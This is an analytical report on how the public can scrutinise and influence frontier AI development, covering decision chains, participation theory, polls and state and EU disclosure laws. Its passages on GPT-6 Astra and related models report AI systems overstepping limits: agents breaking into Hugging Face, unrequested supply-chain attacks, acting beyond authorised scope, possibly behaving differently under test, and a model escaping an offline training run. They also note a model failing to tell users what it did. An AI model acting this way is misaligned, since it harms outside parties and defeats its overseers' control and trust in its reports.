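# How the public can scrutinise and influence the development of highly autonomous AI

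## How advanced AI gets built and who makes the decisions

Highly autonomous AI systems carry out long, economically valuable tasks with little human direction, such as writing and testing software over several hours or searching a company's network for security flaws. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, can train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies, their suppliers, their investors and some governments decide how fast the technology advances and on what terms. People outside that group can learn about these decisions and influence them through elections, planning hearings, lawsuits and other means, but no single institution brings these together, and most are older than the AI industry.

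The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system can get into a health database, or take over part of someone's job, long before it meets that definition, so the looser definition above suits questions of public control better. OpenAI itself now focuses less on a future AGI and more on the present in the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

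### Who takes part

Companies now build nearly all advanced AI. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable new models in 2025. Universities train many of the researchers and study finished models, but build few themselves. Training a model requires specialised chips, which come mainly from Nvidia, as well as data centres and a great deal of electricity. The International Energy Agency, which Daly also cites, found that data centres' demand for electricity rose 17 per cent in 2025, while overall demand rose 3 per cent. Investors pay for much of this before the models earn anything.

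Outside organisations check the developers' work. Private evaluators such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and for a tendency to act without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, does similar work and gets access to some models before launch, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). Standards bodies are only now being formed. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. The plan is based on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission,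 oversees it, and that the new authority would have no such overseer.

The United States government has so far preferred to ask AI developers for cooperation rather than require it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies* reported that the large AI companies worked closely with the White House on the order and the framework that followed, but that the public will not see the details, many of which the government intends to classify. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still secret in September.

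Voluntary cooperation can still involve government pressure. In June, OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 model after the White House raised concerns (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). De Mooy (2026), an AI policy consultant, reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a two-week restricted rollout followed, and that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the same period. She accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, but objects that officials have published neither the thresholds nor the timelines, although export-control rules have combined public thresholds with classified assessment methods for decades. She says the process has relied on government pressure and on companies probably judging that resisting would hurt them more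 than complying.

### The chain of decisions

Developers and others make roughly seven decisions about a model, from the first investment to the response to an accident. In practice these overlap, since a developer may be raising money, training one model and releasing another in the same week.

| Decision | Who decides | Who has a right to know | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financing | Company directors, investors and lenders | Shareholders, and the wider public once a company sells shares on a stock market | Directors, and investors who withhold their money |
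| Siting and power | Developers, data-centre firms and power companies, with permission from local and state authorities | Those authorities and, in most places, residents | Residents and local councils |
| Training run | The developer | No one under federal AI policy; some state and EU laws add duties | The developer's own staff |
| Use inside the company | The developer | As for training | The developer's own staff |
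| Safety evaluation | The developer, which chooses most of the tests and the outside testers | As for training | Evaluators, who can publish criticism but cannot stop a model |
| Release | The developer, sometimes after talks with the White House | The federal government, if the developer agrees; some state and EU laws add duties | The federal government, through export controls or informal pressure |
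| Response to incidents | The developer and the organisations it has harmed | Mainly a matter of state and EU law | Regulators, state prosecutors and injured parties, usually afterwards |

Outsiders have the strongest rights at the start and end of AI development. Residents can oppose a data centre before it is built, and a prosecutor can sue after something goes wrong. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Between those stages, developers answer mainly to themselves for their decisions about training, internal use and most testing.

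A developer also watches its rivals. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could be less safe if one developer paused while others continued, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic's reasoning is right, even a developer that wants to slow down is not fully free to do so, and pressure on a single company will achieve less than its critics hope.

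### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and the weeks before and after show in unusual detail which parts of the chain outsiders can see. They could not see the first two links. In three statements about Astra between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI did not say where it trained the model, where the power came from, or what the training cost.

The training came to light because of an accident. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI said Astra was not involved, but the company responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. The public learned about the pause in stages. Staff mentioned a slowdown at a security conference in early August. On 18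 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the two-week pause as already over and disclosed that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI did not disclose that the pause had applied to some of Astra's training until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

One finding did reach the public almost at once. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra. Under the company's safety framework, a model is critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI published the conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter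 security rules, and promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model. Axios got the news first. A White House official told the outlet that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release. The federal framework did not require the company to tell anyone.

OpenAI had meanwhile paused its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August and announced the restart four days later, when it also said it had judged that Astra did meet the critical threshold and would come out soon. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI had also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before using it internally. The company described this requirement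 in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model.

At first the public had only the developer's own safety results. OpenAI reported on 1 September that it had tested whether models could be tempted to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. AISI had also tested Astra before its release, but its findings reached the press only at the end of September, when customers had been using the model for weeks. In AISI's simulations, Astra completed supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and in some runs Astra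 went ahead even after explicit instructions about which targets were in scope.

These results do not contradict each other. The tasks differed, AISI ran the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. However, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. AISI's figures would have led readers to treat that claim with more caution, but the general public could not compare the two before the release.

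OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor, after internal tests, and the public learned of this from the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said OpenAI wanted a model that would not give up on difficult tasks, but had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised steps. On these facts the decision looks sound. Still, OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and judged the result. If it had decided to release the model, people outside the company would have had no occasion to object, because they did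 not know there was a decision to make.

A different research model caused the last episode of that month. On 20 September, during a training run that was supposed to be offline, it exploited a weakness in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, Mint reported. In August the company had published a rule that staff should pause the activity behind any of its most serious alerts if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this was one of those alerts, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by roughly two hours. Outsiders can work that out only because OpenAI published both the limit and its response time.

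OpenAI disclosed the escape on 25 September and suspended training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore learned of both the August and October restarts only after they had happened. OpenAI disclosed more in these months than federal policy required, including some information that reflected badly on it. But people who thought the safeguards inadequate had no chance to argue against resuming before training restarted.

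### Interfaces and publics

An institutional interface is a standing arrangement through which the public can get information from a decision-maker and put claims to it. OpenAI's statements about Astra gave the public information but no way to put claims to the company. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October, is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). People can put claims to the task force through this consultation, but only for a single report due within 120 days. A planning hearing fits the definition better, because the applicant has to file documents, residents can speak on the record, a council has to vote, and the next applicant goes through the same process.

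OpenAI accepts in *Built for broad benefit* that the future should be shaped by people, institutions and societies, "not only by the companies ...". It is harder to say who those people are, because "the public" covers groups with different stakes in AI and different ways to influence it.

Voters in a country with frontier developers can replace the officials who negotiate with those developers, but elections are slow and cover many issues at once. Austin cites polls in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Federal policy has so far gone the other way. Residents near a data centre live with its noise and demand for power, and they often get a formal hearing, but it covers only the building. Workers stand to lose or change jobs if the systems do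 what OpenAI's charter describes, yet most have no dealings with the developer. The exception is the developer's own employees, who know about decisions before anyone else does.

Users can sanction a developer by cancelling their subscriptions, but this sanction comes late. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers on 17 November. Training and internal testing were already over by then. Daly similarly argues that a person may choose freely from what a screen offers and still have almost no say in who decides what it offers.

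People in countries with no frontier developer have the least influence over how advanced AI gets built. Rai noted that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. Australians can press their own government to complain or to regulate what companies sell in Australia, but they do not elect the American officials who negotiate with OpenAI, and they have no hearing where they can question a training run in another country.

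### Why influence at one link may stop there

Residents who persuade their council to refuse a data centre block that site, but the council has no authority over what a developer trains, and the developer can look for capacity in another county or country. The hearing will also reveal little about the model, because planning authorities ask about land, water and power. Enough refusals could make computing power scarce and slow everyone's training, but this would require many councils to do the same, and it would slow careful training runs as well as reckless ones.

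Political pressure sometimes changes how AI companies have their systems evaluated. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside assessments of their safety controls. In November, OpenAI gave four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models, source code and training data, and connected the step to its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. However, OpenAI granted this access through agreements it signed with the evaluators. The public gained reports to read, but no right to question the evaluators or to have their findings acted on.

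A 30-day review before release is also limited by its timing. It begins after the developer has built the model and spent the money, which gives everyone involved a reason to find the model acceptable. It also comes too late to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape, both of which took place during OpenAI's own testing and training. And a developer can profit from a model it never releases by using it for research on the next one. OpenAI writes in *Built for broad benefit* that it expects AI systems that do AI research to become the main influence on the pace of progress within a few years. If that forecast holds, the public could have a firm say over release but none over the use of AI that most affects the pace of progress.

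## What counts as meaningful public engagement

"Public engagement" can mean anything from a web form to a binding vote. OpenAI's statements about its paused training gave the public new information, whereas a council can block a data centre by voting against it. Scholars of city planning and public administration described this difference long before frontier models existed.

### Arnstein's ladder and Fung's three dimensions

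Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, argued in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) that participation means little unless it gives some power to people who lack it. She ranked the kinds of participation she had seen on a ladder of eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials appoint residents to committees with nothing to do, or treat their attitudes as the problem. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents receive information, give their opinions, or take a few seats on a board that others control. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism because nothing obliges officials to act on what they hear. Residents can bargain with officials, outvote them or run a programme themselves only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen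 control).

The ladder ranks participation on a single scale, from less citizen power to more. Archon Fung, a political scientist at Harvard, objected in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006) that this scale both describes participation and judges it, because it treats more citizen power as always better. On some questions, he argued, the public should advise rather than decide. Fung describes a process by who takes part, how they communicate and how much authority they have. Participants range from officials and experts to people chosen by lot to anyone who wants to come. They may only listen, state their preferences, or work out a joint position through discussion. They may have no authority and gain only what they learn, or they may advise officials, share in a decision or make it.

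Fung's scheme helps show that openness and power need not go together. Anyone may attend a planning hearing, but those who do tend to be better off than their neighbours, and most only state a view. A panel chosen by lot can deliberate for months and still have no authority. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) draws a related distinction between participatory democracy, which seeks to involve as many people as possible through votes, surveys and comments, and deliberative democracy, in which smaller groups spend more time studying the evidence and discussing it.

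For decisions about AI, it helps to separate six things that members of the public might do.

| Form | What people can do | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Read what a decision-maker discloses | The decision-maker | OpenAI's statements about Astra |
| Being consulted | Comment on a proposal | The decision-maker, who may ignore the comments | The Super Intelligence Force's consultation |
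| Deliberating | Hear evidence, argue and form a joint view | Usually the body that convened the group | A citizens' assembly on AI |
| Consenting | Agree or refuse, where refusal stops the project | Those whose permission the project needs | A council's vote on a data centre |
| Contesting | Challenge a decision before a body that can change or stop it | A court or regulator | California's lawsuit against OpenAI |
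| Controlling | Hold the votes, seats or shares that settle the matter | The public or its representatives | Public seats with a majority on a developer's board (hypothetical) |

Consenting and contesting fit badly on Arnstein's ladder. A resident who wins a lawsuit against a project may end it without gaining any part in running it. Consent also works differently for a shared risk than for a personal one. A patient can refuse a drug trial without stopping others from joining, but a person can avoid living alongside a dangerous AI model only if nobody builds it. Consent to shared risks like this has to be collective, through a council, a legislature or a referendum, and the losing side must live with the result.

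### How far AI projects go

Most projects that call themselves participatory only consult people. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, cites a review of 80 initiatives that invited affected people to help design or oversee AI systems. The review found that the vast majority consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. According to the article, participation also tends to be concentrated in design, data collection and model development, and to decline once a system is running, even though updates and new uses keep changing the system.

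The post does not explain how the reviewers chose the 80 initiatives or measured participants' power, so the finding supports "most" but not a more exact figure. The sample also includes only projects that set out to involve people, so the review probably makes the field look more participatory than it is.

Cost is part of the explanation. The researcher's team is working with partners in Malawi on a voice-based system for reporting crises. Community councils are meant to oversee its data practices, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants there cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. The post describes the project as an early experiment, which has not yet shown that the councils can govern the system well.

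Token participation can also do harm, because a company that has asked for comments can cite the consultation as a reason to go ahead, even if the comments changed nothing. Researchers call this "participation washing". *To be truly participative* therefore recommends that governments and companies say whether they sought advice or shared binding power.

### Five tests

The following checklist of five tests is this report's own summary of the literature, and another writer could reasonably divide the material differently. Anyone applying the tests has to name a particular decision first, because the same process can be early enough to influence one decision but too late for another.

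To pass the timing test, engagement must let people speak before the choice is fixed. Neither Arnstein nor Fung treats timing as a separate dimension, but it matters a great deal here because a developer can finish a training run before outsiders know it exists. A single early meeting is not enough either, because developers keep changing a model after they release it.

People also need enough information to judge the choice. They did not have it for GPT-6 Astra, because the AI Security Institute's results came out only after the release. It is useful for the public to know how often a model attacks systems outside its assigned task, for example, but they do not need working code for the attack, which is mainly useful to criminals.

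Capacity means the time, money and expertise to use that information. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which began in 2019, did well on this test. Its 150 members were chosen by lot, and Ter-Minassian reports that the organisers paid them, compensated them for lost earnings and provided legal and technical experts over seven sessions. The rest of the public got much less support. They sent in more than 1,000 contributions online, but the convention's members had too little time to consider them properly.

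Public engagement passes the answer test if the decision-maker must give reasons for accepting or rejecting what people said. Brazil's work on an AI law shows how a process can fall short despite extensive consultation. A commission drafted a bill over 240 days of meetings, seminars and public hearings, senators later incorporated 85 amendments, and the Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The data protection authority ran its own consultation on AI. Yet Ter-Minassian found little detail on how the authority had used the contributions, and could not tell whether public comments had directly changed the bill. Some may have, but the people who wrote them cannot know without a published answer.

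Effect means that public input can change the result, not that the public must always win. The French president promised to submit the French climate convention's 149 proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to direct implementation. The government then weakened several of the main proposals in its 2021 climate law. The convention had some effect, since the law drew on its work, but its members could not hold the president to his promise.

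Adding up a score out of five would mislead, because better briefing papers cannot make up for a process that has no effect. The tests also favour formal procedures. Public anger can move a company that has no duty to listen, and political pressure seems to have helped bring about OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators in November. The public can therefore have real influence even when a process does poorly on the tests, but that influence depends on the company's willingness to yield, and the company may be less willing next time.

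### A good consultation after the training run

Suppose a developer finishes a months-long training run and then, before release, holds an exemplary consultation. It pays 300 randomly selected people to take part. Independent evaluators explain their results, including the bad ones. The developer promises to answer every recommendation in public and to accept any condition on release that two thirds of the group support.

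This process passes all five tests for the decision to release the model. The group could delay the launch, restrict the riskiest functions to a few testers, or keep the model off the market, which is far more power than most consultations offer. But for the decision to train the model, the process fails on timing, and therefore on effect, because the developer has already spent the money and built the model. Thieves could steal it, and the developer could use it internally to help build its successor unless the group's conditions cover internal use. The money already spent would also make approval more likely, as with the federal review before release.

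Consulting the public before a training run has a different weakness, because even the developer does not yet know exactly what the model will be able to do. OpenAI concluded only a month before Astra's release that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in the model. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): the effects of a technology are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they are clear, it has become hard to change. Consulting the public after training would give them more information, but it would fail the timing test.

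One way round this is to consult the public twice, before the training run and after the evaluations. Before the run, the public could help decide its purpose, the security it requires and the test results that would halt it. After the evaluations, people could judge whether the model met those conditions and help set the terms of the next run. The developer could not honestly cite a consultation on release as public approval for having trained the model.

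### What opinion polls can show

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and large majorities wanted rules. Austin cites 86 per cent support for independent safety standards, a figure from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September. The pollsters asked about requiring these standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent were opposed. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80 per cent favoured letting the federal government block a risky system.

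Support for a pause varies much more. A Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Another 14 per cent wanted to keep the current pace and 5 per cent to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the poll. In a mid-October CNBC poll, however, 52 per cent wanted advanced AI paused until Congress adopts safety rules, while 32 per cent wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* gives the sample as 1,000 registered voters and the margin of error as 3.1 points. Austin cites a higher figure from The Wall Street Journal, 63 per cent for a pause, and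 adds that 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation, but gives neither the exact questions nor the sample.

So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in a few weeks. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate answer, but in the CNBC question, as UA.News describes it, people who wanted to slow down had to choose between pausing and carrying on. The Journal's question apparently put AI and data centres together, and some people oppose data centres because of noise or electricity bills. The samples also differed, since not all adults are registered voters.

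Polls that word the question differently show that many people are undecided. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, while nearly a third were unsure or gave no answer. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few of the 2,051 adults polled wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the country needed it to compete. The safest reading of all these polls is that most Americans want AI companies to go more carefully and under firmer rules, though whether a majority wants a halt depends on the question asked.

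Polls measure opinion, but even a perfectly worded one would not be engagement. Respondents answer questions that someone else chose, usually alone and within minutes, and they cannot ask for evidence or propose a different option. No developer or official has to reply to them. Arnstein counted attitude surveys among the most common methods of consultation, but she meant surveys that officials used in planning a neighbourhood, and most of these polls are less closely connected to a decision. They may still make a politician worry about the next election, but respondents have no way to ensure that.

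Polls have one advantage over hearings, which is that a good sample includes people who would never attend a hearing. They can also show when people agree on a goal but not on who should be in charge. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach. Asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president.

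### The argument for public influence

So far the discussion has assumed that the public ought to have a say, which some philosophers doubt. The usual argument is that AI developers impose large risks on people who never agreed to them, and that such people have a claim to a say in the decision. On this view, markets and existing institutions do not give them one, so someone should create new forms of public influence or strengthen the old ones.

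The easiest claim to defend is that developers impose risks on outsiders. Hugging Face did not volunteer for OpenAI's cybersecurity test, and the patients in the Australian health database did not agree to let an AI model access it. Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology and the freedom to use it. That tradeoff may be sensible, but Altman was describing it on behalf of the whole world.

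The people exposed to AI's risks should not each have a veto over its development. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and requiring everyone's prior agreement would rule out driving altogether. Slowing AI down can also harm people, if it delays a medical treatment. But public bodies limit the danger drivers may impose, through licences, insurance and speed limits, so the comparison with driving supports public rules for AI at least as well as it supports leaving developers alone. The argument does not depend on the most disputed forecasts, such as human extinction, because break-ins that have already happened show that outsiders bear some of the risk.

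It is harder to show that bearing a risk entitles someone to a say in the decision. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all of them, but none has a right to vote on it. Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a vote on it, almost everyone in the world would need a vote on almost everything.

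Nozick's example works because the rejected suitors lose nothing that was theirs. People whose hospital records leak do lose something they had a right to. Still, a right to privacy might call for legal protection and compensation rather than a say in decisions. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for limited, repairable harm. People have a much stronger claim to be heard beforehand when the harm would be irreversible or more than any company could pay for, because compensation would then be a poor remedy. So the argument supports giving the public a say over the security of a dangerous model far more strongly than it supports a vote on a chatbot's tone.

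In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broad and direct participation in decisions about AI. One of his objections is that such participation does not meet a real need for legitimacy. A state needs democratic legitimacy because it claims the right to rule, but a company does not need it merely because it makes an influential product. This argument is persuasive for most AI products, but less so when a developer's choices about security and pace could expose whole populations to serious harm, because those people cannot opt out of the risk, just as they cannot opt out of a law.

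Himmelreich also argues that participation has its own moral blind spots. For instance, a national vote on an American model could easily disregard the Australians in the database.

### Competence and capture

Even people with a good claim to a say in AI development might use it badly. Ter-Minassian sets out the case for leaving AI to experts: scientific questions are settled by evidence rather than votes, popular accounts of AI swing between doom and miracles, and the technology moves faster than democratic debate. Using AI does not necessarily solve the problem. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), which drew on a survey of 5,154 adults, the researcher Ognyanova concluded that use seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

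Ter-Minassian cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a case where expert rule was necessary, with epidemiologists' knowledge taking precedence over public opinion on lockdowns. But while epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent, weighing those infections against closed schools was a political judgement, which elected governments generally made. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, proposes a similar division of labour for AI, in which the public would set the values and priorities and experts would find technically workable ways to carry them out. Rose, who works on AI at IBM, adds that experts would keep responsibility for matters outside public view, such as national security.

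OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows where the line between technical questions and judgements about risk might run. Testers can measure how often the model exceeds its authorised scope, but a software engineer has no special authority to decide how often is acceptable. The two questions are difficult to separate in practice, because whoever explains to the public what a given failure rate would mean can influence the answer. Some members of the French convention felt that their experts were steering them. Ordinary people can do this kind of work with time and help, as the convention's 149 proposals suggest, though the number of proposals doesn't measure their quality. The objection that the public lacks competence is strong against a snap referendum on a training run, but much weaker against a well-supported group that decides what level of risk is tolerable.

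Organised interests pose a more practical problem. Participation takes time, and a company can pay staff to attend every hearing, while a nurse who works nights cannot attend them all. Himmelreich warns that participation leads to injustices because it demands resources. Campaigners can also exploit open processes, as when activists lobbied members of the French convention near its venue. In the Verasight survey, 43 per cent of American respondents said that industry-drafted regulations are designed mainly to benefit companies, and 9 per cent said that they mainly protect the public. This is evidence of distrust but does not prove capture. Private meetings between executives and officials are also open to capture, and fewer people witness them. Paying participants and selecting them by lot reduce the advantage of well-organised groups, but both have drawbacks.

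Advocates sometimes defend participation by its results instead, especially its effect on trust. Rose cites Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020 while the digital minister Audrey Tang and others introduced new ways of consulting citizens. Over the same period, Taiwan also changed its governing party and came through the first year of the pandemic unusually well, so the consultations can explain only part of the rise, and nobody knows how much. Trust is also a problematic goal, because if consulting people makes them trust a decision more, a company can gain from a consultation that changes nothing.

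### Do markets and elected governments already provide a say?

Markets give some people influence over AI developers, because customers can move to a rival and a company that frightens them will lose money. But a hospital patient whose records an AI agent opens may never have bought anything from the developer. Changing supplier also does little to reduce the risks if every leading developer is taking similar ones.

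The most serious objection is that voters already elect legislators and a president who can regulate AI. Himmelreich argues that additional participation would largely duplicate the structures that democracies already have. On this view, the Trump administration's refusal to slow development is a result of the democratic process, and a government that departs from a poll has not necessarily failed the public. Its leaders may weigh rivalry with China more heavily than a poll respondent does, and voters can remove them. The public also has mixed priorities. El Balad reports that 69 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to keep competing with China.

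Austin replies that federal AI policy has bypassed the normal channels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, opened an investigation of AI companies without announcing it. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the signing of the White House accord with several of those companies, revealed the investigation the next morning, and days later joined the task force that manages the government's relations with them. Congress had not voted on any of this. Austin suggests, though this is an inference about motives, that the accord lets officials approve the cooperation they like while still threatening to use competition law against any they dislike, including a joint slowdown.

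Elections also convey public opinion on AI poorly at present. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Someone who wants a different policy may therefore have no obvious candidate to vote for. Voters also cannot hold officials to a testing framework that those officials keep secret.

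These faults in how existing institutions work do not by themselves show that a country needs new ones. Himmelreich proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, without adding more direct participation. An agency that published its thresholds, heard objections before a training run or release, and gave reasons that a court could review would do much to meet both his argument and the five tests. The voluntary federal review does none of these things.

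## What the public is entitled to know about AI developers

Information about an AI model can get out of its developer in several ways. The law may require the company to publish the information or to report it to a regulator, which may keep the report confidential. Outsiders may inspect the company's systems and write up what they find. Employees and journalists may reveal information without the company's agreement, as when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies also disclose information voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it announced the pause in its training, but then they choose when to disclose it and what to leave out.

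A report to a regulator may never reach the public. It can help an official deal with a danger, but voters who never hear of the danger cannot judge how the official handled it.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the first American law written for frontier developers, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

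These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, decide whether their safeguards are adequate, and use outside assessors. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that no human supervised.

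SB 53 also makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. If OpenAI wrote its 30-minute limit for clearing serious alerts into its framework and then exceeded the limit, California could seek a penalty. This gives companies a reason to promise little and to word their promises vaguely. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

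Officials receive more information than the public does, especially about models that a company has not released. A company does not have to publish a report when it only uses a model internally, because internal use does not count as deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

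The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so a journalist cannot get them by filing a request. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office can choose whether to review those reports, whereas it must review reports from developers.

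Under SB 53, the public would have learned little about the decisions behind GPT-6 Astra. The law does not require a developer to announce a training run, or to disclose that it has paused or restarted one. A developer must publish a summary of its own assessments and say how far outsiders were involved, but the law does not clearly require it to publish the outsiders' findings. So OpenAI could probably have complied without publishing the AI Security Institute's results on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

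### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and New York (the RAISE Act) have taken up the same subject. New York's governor signed its act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they will have to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

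Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal with auditing. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a reason to submit to checks, but certifiers might have been lenient to win their business. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. The public can learn from a register who carried out an audit, but not what the auditor found.

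The European Union's AI Act (2024) gives officials stronger inspection powers than any of these. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Every company that puts such a model on the European market must publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for older models, and most must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk, and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Officials may therefore learn of a large training run before it ends, which no American law ensures, while the public gets a list of the models classed as posing systemic risk.

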